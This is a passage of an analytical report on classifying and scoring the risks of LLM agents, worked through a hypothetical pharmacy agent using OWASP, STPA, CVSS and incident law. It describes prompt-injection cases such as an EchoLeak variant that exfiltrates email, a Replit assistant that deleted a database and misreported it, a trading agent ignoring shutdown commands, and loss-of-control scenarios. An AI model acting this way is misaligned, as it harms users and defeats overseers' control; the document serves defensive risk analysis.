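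They divide an agent's work into belief (its picture of the world), intention (its plan) and permission (what the system lets it do). They then propose letting an action through only if trust sufficiently outweighs risk:

safety margin = (trust in the belief × trust in the intention) ÷ risk of the action

Suppose the pharmacy scores its agent's belief at 0.9 and its intention at 0.8, whose product is 0.72. Looking up an order has a risk of 0.1, so the margin is 0.72 / 0.1 = 7.2, and the lookup runs. Shipping a parcel has a risk of 0.6, so the margin is 1.2, and the software asks a person. If the request came from an unfamiliar address and the belief score fell to 0.4, the margin for shipping would be 0.53, and the software would refuse.

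The pharmacy would have to invent these scores. They would help more with suspicious emails than with honest mistakes. For example, the customer whose doctor had stopped a tablet wrote from her usual address, and a repeat is a routine plan, so both trust scores would probably have been high.

Shi and colleagues also prove that no program can decide in advance, for every possible agent, whether that agent will ever break a fixed set of permissions. They imagine an agent that runs an arbitrary computation and performs a forbidden deletion only if the computation finishes. A perfect checker of agents could then tell whether any computation finishes, which is known to be impossible. The pharmacy doesn't need to predict forbidden tool calls, though, because ordinary software can block each one as it arrives. Calls that the permissions allow but nobody wants are a harder problem.

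The mismatch describes those calls well, whether the agent is confused or controlled by an attacker. As a category, though, it is nearly as broad as Schneier's integrity, since almost every harmful authorised action would fit. Its advantage is the remedy it suggests, making permissions depend on what the agent has been reading.

### The OWASP list

OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published ten risks for agents in December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, tie most of them to real incidents. The ten are of several kinds:

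- Ways to attack: agent goal hijack, memory and context poisoning, human-agent trust exploitation.
- Weaknesses: identity and privilege abuse, supply chain vulnerabilities, insecure communication between agents.
- Things that go wrong as a result: tool misuse, unexpected code execution, cascading failures, rogue agents.

The same incident can therefore fit several entries on the list. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describes a variant of EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An attacker hides an instruction in an email to a company. When an employee later asks Copilot to summarise the thread, Copilot sends the conversation and earlier attachments to the attacker. Sotiropoulos lists this under goal hijack, but the assistant also misuses its email tool.

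The entry for rogue agents fits its example only loosely. Sotiropoulos describes such agents as compromised or malicious, but the example is a Replit assistant that deleted a database when nobody had attacked it. According to Sotiropoulos, the assistant invented a maintenance task for itself and later gave misleading answers about the deletion.

A security team can use the list to decide what to test, and overlaps will only make it repeat some work. But the case of the cholesterol tablets doesn't clearly fit any category on the list. Nobody hijacked the agent, poisoned its memory or exploited anyone's trust, and Sotiropoulos describes tool misuse as involving manipulated prompts or privileges. A list of causes compiled from known incidents can omit a harmful action that nobody has reported yet, just as a list of properties can omit a property.

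### Starting from the losses

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a safety engineering method that the six agencies recommend for agents. The analyst starts with the losses to prevent and works back to their causes. Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain in the *STPA Handbook* that accidents can happen even when every part of a system works as designed. For example, a car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When the cars travelled by ferry, the device disabled them all, and the ferries were stuck until enough tow trucks arrived.

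In *Systems thinking for safety and security*, Young and Leveson (2013) adapted the method for security and called the result STPA-Sec. They argue that security and safety specialists have the same basic task, preventing losses. They put less weight on who might attack and more on how the system got into a state that an attacker could exploit.

In *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, Leveson defines safety as the absence of losses, including those caused deliberately and damage to a business's reputation. That would make security a part of safety. An analyst can use STPA without accepting this definition, because the method works for any loss someone considers unacceptable.

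Here is how the pharmacy could apply it to one action, shipping a repeat prescription.

The analyst first asks the people with a stake in the system what they can't accept losing. For the pharmacy and its patients, the losses might be:

- L1: A patient is injured or dies.
- L2: Somebody learns about a patient's medicines who has no good reason to know.
- L3: The pharmacy loses money or its licence.

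Safety and privacy are now in the analysis, and nobody has had to decide whether they are kinds of integrity.

Next come the hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough:

- H1: A patient has medicine that is dangerous for them to take (L1, L3).
- H2: A patient runs out of medicine that they need (L1, L3).
- H3: Somebody else has a patient's parcel (L1, L2).

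"The model misreads an email" is a possible cause of a hazard, rather than a hazard itself. Leveson and Thomas warn that an analyst who names causes this early will tend to overlook others.

The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram showing who directs whom and what information comes back. The pharmacists instruct the agent, the agent sends orders to the warehouse, and the warehouse sends parcels to patients. Emails, dispatch confirmations and notices from doctors' surgeries flow the other way. The agent also has a process model, which is the information about a patient that it currently treats as true. The diagram could already expose a fault, because nothing in it requires the agent to read the rest of a patient's record before sending an order.

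There are four ways in which a control action can be unsafe, and the analyst tries each of them:

| Kind | Unsafe case | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does not ship | The lorry driver has two days of epilepsy tablets left | H2 |
| The agent ships | The patient's doctor has stopped the tablet, or she is taking an antibiotic that interacts with it | H1 |
| It ships too early, too late or in the wrong order | It ships before saving her new address, so the parcel goes to her former husband | H3 |
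| It stops too soon or continues too long | A standing monthly supply continues after the treatment has ended | H1 |

The last kind applies only to actions that have a duration, so it fits a monthly supply but not a single parcel. Each entry describes the patient's actual situation, not the agent's information about it. An analyst can reverse each entry to get a rule, such as "the agent must not ship a tablet after the patient's doctor has stopped it".

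Finally, the analyst looks for scenarios that could lead to each unsafe action. For the stopped tablet, they might include these:

| Where it goes wrong | By accident | By attack |
|---|---|---|
| Information on its way to the agent | The surgery's notice arrives two days late | Somebody intercepts the notice |
| The agent's picture of the patient | It misreads her email | A planted note tells it that the doctor has restarted the tablet |
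| The agent's way of deciding | Its instructions are to send everything on the repeat list | A hidden instruction in an email tells it to send everything |

All six scenarios end in the same unsafe action, and the patient receives the same tablets. Leveson and Thomas write that including security at this stage takes "only one additional possibility", which is that an adversary caused the flaw. They also ask the analyst to consider how a correct order could go wrong later, for instance if the warehouse packed last month's list or an intruder altered the order on the way.

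The pharmacy can now look for one remedy for both accidents and attacks. Just before dispatch, the warehouse software could check with the surgery's system that each tablet is still current. That check would stop the parcel in all six scenarios, unless the attacker who intercepted the notice could also forge the surgery's reply. The pharmacy would therefore need to authenticate the reply, an ordinary security measure that here protects a patient from injury.

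### What the method has found in LLM agents

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapted the method to a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment when it tells the user's colleagues about the change. No attacker is involved, and the researchers point out that most work on controlling information flow in agents covers only prompt injection.

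They started with what each person values, which is privacy for the user and prompt news of changes for the colleagues. From this they derived two rules that software can enforce. Every change to an event must lead to one email to each attendee, and no email may contain details that should be kept private from its recipient. They then described the agent in Alloy, a language for modelling systems, and had its analyser search every possible run up to a fixed length. The analyser quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the agent could still reschedule meetings when the rules were in force.

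This was a model of an agent, not a working one, and the guarantee holds only if somebody has correctly labelled the appointment as private. Doshi and colleagues also chose the example to illustrate their approach, so it doesn't show that an ordinary privacy review would have missed the leak.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA and two related methods to a coding agent inside an imaginary AI company based on real companies' public documents. In one STPA scenario, staff rightly decide to shut the agent down but act too late because the alert sat in a queue or the approval procedure was slow. A related method showed how safeguards could weaken together over months, as exceptions accumulate, staff remove alarms that never go off, and reviewers face more and more code.

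Testing the model by itself would not reveal either problem, because both arise from how people and software work together. But Carlucci and colleagues have not confirmed that either problem occurs at a real company. They also ruled out older methods, such as fault trees, by argument, without running them for comparison. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found everything the older methods found and more. However, they advocate the method, and they wrote in 2018, before LLM agents of this kind existed.

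### Objections

The most obvious objection is the effort required. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) gives the example of a small system with five components and 20 control actions, which could produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. Leveson and Thomas say that STPA costs much less than the older methods, but it would still be an added cost for a small company that has never used any of them.

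An LLM can do some of the drafting. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that LLMs were effective at working through a checklist of ways a control action can go wrong. Carlucci and colleagues also used an LLM to suggest scenarios, but caution that this can skew which scenarios people consider. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an STPA of this kind of tool. The hazards included unlogged calls to the model and a tampered system description that steered the results.

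The results also depend on the analyst. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different people using the same documents would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. In the pharmacy example, an analyst who drew the boundary tightly around the agent might leave out the surgery and never consider a late notice. The method prompts the analyst to ask when shipping a tablet would be dangerous, but it takes a pharmacist to know that some antibiotics interact with it.

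STPA doesn't produce a common score either. The analyst considers the worst that could happen, not how often it will happen. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking findings by the losses they lead to, which orders them by severity but not by likelihood. Carlucci and colleagues left their findings unranked because they had no operational data.

This makes systems hard to compare. An official can compare NIST's three ratings for a payroll database with those for a power plant and see at once which needs more protection. But two hazard analyses might each run to hundreds of entries, with different losses and boundaries, and a longer list might only mean that the analyst was more thorough.

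### Causes and consequences together

An organisation doesn't have to choose between properties and causes. It can record a cause, so that engineers know what to fix, and a property, so that managers know what kind of harm to deal with. The agencies already do something like this in one scenario, where a structural fault leads to failures of availability, integrity and confidentiality. The pharmacy's records might look like this:

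| Incident | Cause | Attacker? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads an email and ships a stopped tablet | Behaviour | No | Safety |
| A hidden instruction makes it ship the same tablet | Behaviour | Yes | Safety, integrity |
| It tells an employer about the driver's epilepsy | Design: the software checks who is asking but not what the reply contains | No | Privacy, confidentiality |
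| It sends a man his former wife's order history | Privilege | Yes | Privacy, confidentiality |
| Long, muddled emails use up its computing budget | Structure | Yes | Availability |

The agencies put both accidental misreading and prompt injection under behaviour, so the table needs a column for attackers. The pharmacy can then keep accidents and attacks in the same records and send only the attacks to the people who hunt for intruders.

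Reliability is hard to place in the last column. The wrong tablets harm a patient and the wrong refund harms the pharmacy, but unreliability does not harm either of them apart from harms like these. An agent's error rate mostly describes how often harm will occur, so it belongs with the causes. Privacy and safety describe harm to people, so they belong with the consequences. The three candidates are therefore different kinds of thing, though people usually propose them together.

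Integrity belongs under both causes and losses. A false note in the agent's memory, for example, results from Monday's injected email and causes Friday's wrong parcel. The pharmacy can record the whole chain of events, but it then has to decide which consequence counts as the incident.

STPA doesn't make the list of properties unnecessary either, because somebody still has to name the losses at the start. A team of programmers might think only of stolen data and downtime. A list that also included privacy and safety would make them more likely to ask about an employer who learns too much or a patient who takes the wrong tablet.

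The pharmacy also doesn't have to analyse everything its agent does. The agent's main consequential actions are paying refunds, shipping medicines, editing records and sending emails. Checking each of these four actions for four kinds of error gives 16 questions to start with, few enough for a pharmacist and an engineer to work through together.

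## What depends on the choice in scoring, controls and incident reporting?

The pharmacy can label incidents in its records however it likes, but it has less say over the rules that determine which software flaws its suppliers fix first, which controls an organisation must install and which failures it must report. Most of those rules rely on confidentiality, integrity and availability, so a harm that fits none of the three may receive a low score, require no controls and go unreported.

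### A flaw that scores zero

Security teams often choose which software flaws to fix first by their scores under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which run from 0 to 10. Version 3.1, from 2019, combines how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw with how much damage the exploit would do. For a flaw that affects only one system, NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, from the US National Vulnerability Database, give the damage as

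impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for no loss, 0.22 for a low loss and 0.56 for a high loss. If the impact is 0, the score is 0. Otherwise the score is the impact plus the exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10.

Suppose the software behind the pharmacy's agent has two flaws, both as easy to exploit as the scale allows. Each then has an exploitability of 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89.

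The first flaw lets anyone on the internet read every customer's order history. It affects only confidentiality, so the impact is 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.60 and the score is 7.5, which is rated high.

The second flaw makes the agent send an early repeat to any customer who asks, so somebody could stockpile strong painkillers and sell them. The order records are accurate, nobody learns anything they shouldn't, and the service keeps running, so C, I and A are all 0. The impact is 6.42 × (1 − 1) = 0, so the flaw scores 0 even though the people who buy the painkillers could die.

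An analyst could avoid the zero by calling the early repeat a loss of integrity. Rating the loss low would bring the score to 5.3, and rating it high would bring it to 7.5. Two competent analysts could therefore reasonably differ by up to 7.5 points out of 10, depending on how broadly they read "integrity".

### Safety in CVSS 4.0

FIRST, a non-profit organisation that supports incident response teams, publishes the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*. The current edition is version 4.0 (2023). SecurityWeek quotes FIRST as saying that the new safety ratings make the system more applicable to industrial controls and connected devices.

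Safety appears in two places, and only one affects the score:

- A supplier can add a supplemental note that a flaw could injure people. The note is optional and never changes the score.
- The organisation that uses the product can give the value "Safety" to the flaw's effect on the integrity or availability of other systems, which for this purpose include people. This does change the score.

CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ4* sorts every combination of effects on other systems into three levels. Any combination that includes the safety value goes to the highest level. Without it, even a total loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability in those systems reaches only the middle level. An organisation can use the safety value only if it can predict at least one major injury. The value is the same for any harm at or above that threshold, whether one broken hip or fifty deaths.

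Leaving this judgement to the user makes sense, because a company that sells database software can't know whether a customer will use it to store recipes or prescriptions. But FIRST observes that vendors and public vulnerability databases typically publish only base scores, which leave out the user's adjustments. A small pharmacy that relied on the published score would not see the effect of the safety value.

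The safety value also requires that the flaw affect the integrity or availability of the vulnerable system. If the analyst finds neither effect in the painkiller case, the score stays at zero. A leak that gives a violent former husband a customer's new address doesn't qualify either, because confidentiality has no safety value. FIRST therefore treats safety as a more serious form of integrity or availability loss, and it still lists threats to life among the factors outside the scope of CVSS.

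### A score for autonomy

CVSS has no entry for how much a system does without review. OWASP's AI scoring project, AIVSS, adds one. Version 0.8, from March 2026, starts with a CVSS 4.0 base score and rates ten features of the agent at 0, 0.5 or 1:

- acting without human approval
- access to powerful tools
- control through ordinary language
- use of its surroundings to make decisions
- unpredictable behaviour
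- decisions that nobody can trace
- memory that lasts between sessions
- changes of identity or role
- work with other agents
- the ability to modify itself

With F as the sum of the ten ratings, the calculation is

uplift = (10 − base) × (F ÷ 10) × T

final score = (base + uplift) × M

T is 1 if attackers already use the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has shown how to exploit it and 0.5 if the exploit is only theoretical. M is 1 for weak safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

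In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually steers an online assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The base score is 2.1 and F is 6.5, so the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 ≈ 4.98. The final score is 7.1, which moves the flaw from low to high severity. OWASP concludes that in such cases the organisation should restrict the agent's autonomy, tools or memory, because patching the original flaw will do little. This advice is useful, and the organisation couldn't get it from a CVSS score alone.

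However, acting without approval counts for no more than any of the other nine features. The assistant's score would fall from 7.1 to 6.7 if a person approved everything it did, and rise to 7.5 if it needed no approval. Review should almost certainly count for more with an agent that ships medicines than with an assistant that only answers questions.

The formula's result also reflects the agent more than the harm. Applied literally to the painkiller flaw, with a base score of 0 and F again at 6.5, it gives 10 × 0.65 × 0.97 ≈ 6.3. That is higher than the base score, but a flaw that made the agent sign its emails twice would also go from 0 to 6.3.

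In another of OWASP's examples, malware feeds false readings to an agent that runs a water treatment plant, and the agent shuts off a city's supply. OWASP rates the losses of integrity and availability within the system as high, but it records no effect outside the system and does not use the safety value. The agent's features raise the score from 6.9 to 9.2, which is appropriately high, but the score does not reflect that people may be hurt.

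Across all ten examples, the base scores range from 2.1 to 9.4 and the final scores from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven rated critical. The risks are meant to be serious and the examples assume weak safeguards, which partly explains the high final scores, but a team deciding what to fix first needs a wider range.

OWASP says the project's contributors agreed on 0.67 as a provisional figure, which data from real use may change. It also warns against averaging the scores, because they give an order and not a quantity. CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level*, another page on the project, recommends rating an agent's autonomy and influence periodically for the whole system instead of for every flaw. That seems better, since the pharmacy's agent has the same freedom to act whichever flaw somebody finds.

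### Impact ratings and required controls

Scores apply to individual flaws, while NIST's FIPS 199 is a standard for rating whole systems. If the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which posts medicines to patients, ran the pharmacy and had to follow the federal rules, it would rate integrity high because a deleted allergy record could kill someone. It would also rate availability high because some patients can't miss a dose. Under a companion standard, FIPS 200, one high rating makes the whole system high-impact, so the department would start from the strictest of three sets of controls in NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53.

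Even without a safety category, a dangerous system therefore still gets strict controls, but the strictest set deals mainly with matters such as access, logging, backups and recovery. The catalogue also contains controls for fail-safe procedures and for a restricted "safe mode", but none of the three standard sets includes them. The department could add them and write its own rule about interacting medicines, but a high rating doesn't require either step.

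Organisations can adapt the scheme, though they may change the impact levels more readily than the categories. Clayton State University's *FIPS 199* says that definitions developed for bodies such as the Army and the CIA do not scale well to a university. It therefore redefines low, moderate and high impact, but still applies these levels to losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

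SP 800-53 integrates privacy more fully than safety. The fourth revision, in 2013, put privacy controls in a separate appendix. The fifth, in 2020, moved them into the main catalogue and added a family of controls on processing personal information and being open about it. NIST also published a separate set of privacy controls that applies regardless of a system's impact rating.

The catalogue also divides the work between security programmes, which protect information and systems from unauthorised activity, and privacy programmes, which manage the risks to people from the processing of their information, including processing the organisation has authorised. Somebody therefore has to ask whether the pharmacy's log contains more information than it should, even if it is well protected.

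Privacy has gained controls and people responsible for them without NIST adding a fourth category to FIPS 199, where privacy still comes under confidentiality. This is good evidence that a concern can get proper attention without becoming a security category. But privacy had laws and specialist staff to support it, and the safety of an agent's decisions has no comparable support.

### Is it an incident?

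One night, a manager asks the pharmacy's agent to remove duplicate customer records. It deletes the duplicates but also 3,000 genuine records, some with notes about allergies. The agent has permission to delete records, and no attacker is involved. Staff restore a backup by noon, and nobody is hurt.

Under the US statute for federal agencies, an event can count as an incident in two ways. The first is if it actually or imminently jeopardises confidentiality, integrity or availability "without lawful authority". The deletion damaged integrity and availability, but the statute doesn't specify whether software with the necessary permission has lawful authority. If such software does, the deletion is not an incident on this ground.

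The second way an event can count as an incident is by violating, or imminently threatening to violate, the law, security policies, security procedures or acceptable use policies. If the pharmacy had a security policy that agents must not delete customer records without approval, the deletion is an incident. Without such a policy, it may not be one unless it broke a law on keeping medical records. An organisation with careless policies could therefore have fewer incidents to report than a careful one.

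The European Union's NIS2 Directive covers organisations in important sectors, including many healthcare providers. It defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or of services that depend on network and information systems. The definition lists authenticity separately, whereas the US statute includes it under integrity. The EU definition doesn't mention authority or require an attacker, so the deletion is plainly an incident.

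The pharmacy would have to report the incident only if it was significant, meaning that it caused, or could have caused, severe disruption or financial loss to the pharmacy, or considerable damage to other people. Missing allergy notes might well meet the last test, even though staff restored them in time. The pharmacy would then have to send an early warning within 24 hours, stating whether it suspects a malicious or unlawful act, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Member states had to apply these rules from 18 October 2024, though several passed their national laws late.

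EU data protection law would probably cover the deletion too, because its definition of a personal data breach includes the accidental destruction of personal data through a breach of security.

The EU's AI Act starts from the harm. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
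- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The deletion probably isn't a reportable incident, since nobody was hurt and the records were recovered. A lawyer could argue that it infringed the customers' right to data protection, but that argument would be weak for a morning's disruption. If a doctor had relied on a record with a missing allergy and the patient had died, the deletion would have qualified.

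The woman who took a cholesterol tablet with an antibiotic gives almost the opposite result:

| Definition | The agent deletes records, and staff restore them | The agent sends interacting tablets, and the patient goes to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| US statute, loss without lawful authority | Arguably not | No, unless integrity covers the decision |
| US statute, violation of law or policy | Only if a law or policy forbade it | Only if a law or policy forbade it |
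| NIS2 | Yes, and reportable if significant | Doubtful |
| AI Act | Probably not | Yes, if the harm to her health is serious |

Even then, the AI Act's reporting duty applies to providers of high-risk systems, and an agent that handles repeat prescriptions may not be high-risk unless it counts as a medical device. The high-risk rules were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, for some systems until August 2028.

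A patient can therefore end up in hospital without anyone having to file a report under the security definitions, even though a deletion that hurt nobody may require one within a day. Adding "safety" to the pharmacy's own list wouldn't change its legal duties, but the pharmacy would at least record the injury.

### Who owns the failure?

Jenkins and colleagues point out that one agent may combine a model, plug-ins, stored data and outside services from several organisations, while the law gives duties to roles such as "provider" and "deployer" that don't neatly match these organisations. In the case of the interacting tablets, the company that trained the model, the company that built the customer-service product and the pharmacy could each say that one of the others should have added the check.

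They call for rules, set in advance, on who monitors an agent after launch, who may suspend it and what evidence would justify approving it again. In a December 2025 draft, NIST similarly urges organisations to assign a human owner for an AI system's actions and to have dedicated lines of communication about AI risks, according to National Law Review's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft of Cyber AI Profile* (2026).

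The choice of categories affects whom an organisation appoints to oversee its agents. OWASP proposes a senior board to decide which kinds of agent an organisation may use, and a committee to classify each agent before launch. Both include a privacy representative. OWASP also proposes a new post, the "AI Reliability & Policy Engineer", to turn the assessments into enforceable limits. The board includes a senior leader who assesses "human impacts", but nobody on either body has safety in their title, so a pharmacy that adopted the scheme could approve its agent without consulting a pharmacist.

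Who has the power to stop the agent matters just as much. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a trading agent misreads an instruction, makes risky trades and ignores shutdown commands, so staff have to disconnect it from the network manually. OWASP wants a shutdown mechanism that works independently of the agent. But if an agent handles repeat prescriptions, a sudden shutdown also stops the urgent ones, and the pharmacist who knows which patients need them may not be allowed to shut the agent down or to prevent a security officer from doing so.

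Testing tends to follow the same divisions. Someone hired to test the agent's confidentiality, integrity and availability would try to steal an order history, plant a false note and flood the agent with emails. They might never try ordering a cholesterol tablet for a test customer who takes an antibiotic, because that isn't an obvious attack on any of the three. Jenkins and colleagues argue that an organisation can't measure compliance or attribute faults until it has defined a breach, and that the definition should include unsafe recommendations, discrimination and manipulation as well as explicit security violations.

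### Responsibility without the means

A security officer could fairly object to this. Officers know about passwords, networks and malware, but they usually don't know which antibiotics interact with which cholesterol tablets. They often can't change the pharmacy's instructions to the agent or require the pharmacy to hire another pharmacist. If safety becomes a security category and the agent then injures someone, the officer may take the blame for someone else's decision.

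Besides being unfair, this could make the system less safe. An officer who expects blame for every injury has a reason to block useful changes or to demand an approval click on every order, which would protect the officer more than the patients. The pharmacists might also stop checking for drug interactions because they think the security team now does it.

The objection is a strong one against giving the security team every category, but a weaker one against having the categories. NIST's catalogue keeps security and privacy controls together, though different programmes are responsible for them. The pharmacy could do the same. The chief pharmacist would be responsible for safety, decide which combinations the software must block and have the power to suspend shipments. The security officer would ensure that no injected email could switch off the check. The customer service manager would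 be responsible for the ordinary error rate. The security officer and the chief pharmacist would also need to agree in advance on when to shut the agent down, because neither can make that decision well alone.

Responsibility for some injuries would still be unclear. If a supplier's update breaks the interaction check, the pharmacist may call it a software problem and the officer may call it a clinical one. Naming an owner for each control would settle that disagreement in a way that a category doesn't.

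### Does a longer list help?

The painkiller flaw scored zero, which shows that a scoring rule can miss a serious danger. The wording of a legal definition can also determine whether anybody reports an event. But there is no evidence that organisations with six security categories injure fewer people, leak less or recover faster than organisations with three.

The scoring systems don't fill this gap. To build CVSS 4.0, FIRST sorted about 15 million possible combinations of ratings into 270 groups and asked experts to compare their severity. This tests whether the scores match expert opinion, not whether using them prevents more harm. OWASP's ten features have even less evidence behind them, because the project hasn't yet calibrated its figures against real deployments.

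NIST moved privacy controls into its main catalogue in 2020. A rise or fall in privacy complaints since then would be weak evidence of the move's effect, because so much else has changed, including the arrival of LLMs.

A direct test wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could give comparable teams the same agent with the same hidden faults, some that an attacker could exploit and some that could only cause accidents. Half the teams would work from confidentiality, integrity and availability, and half from those three plus privacy, safety and reliability. The researchers would have to count the faults of both kinds that each team missed, because a team with six categories has less time for each.
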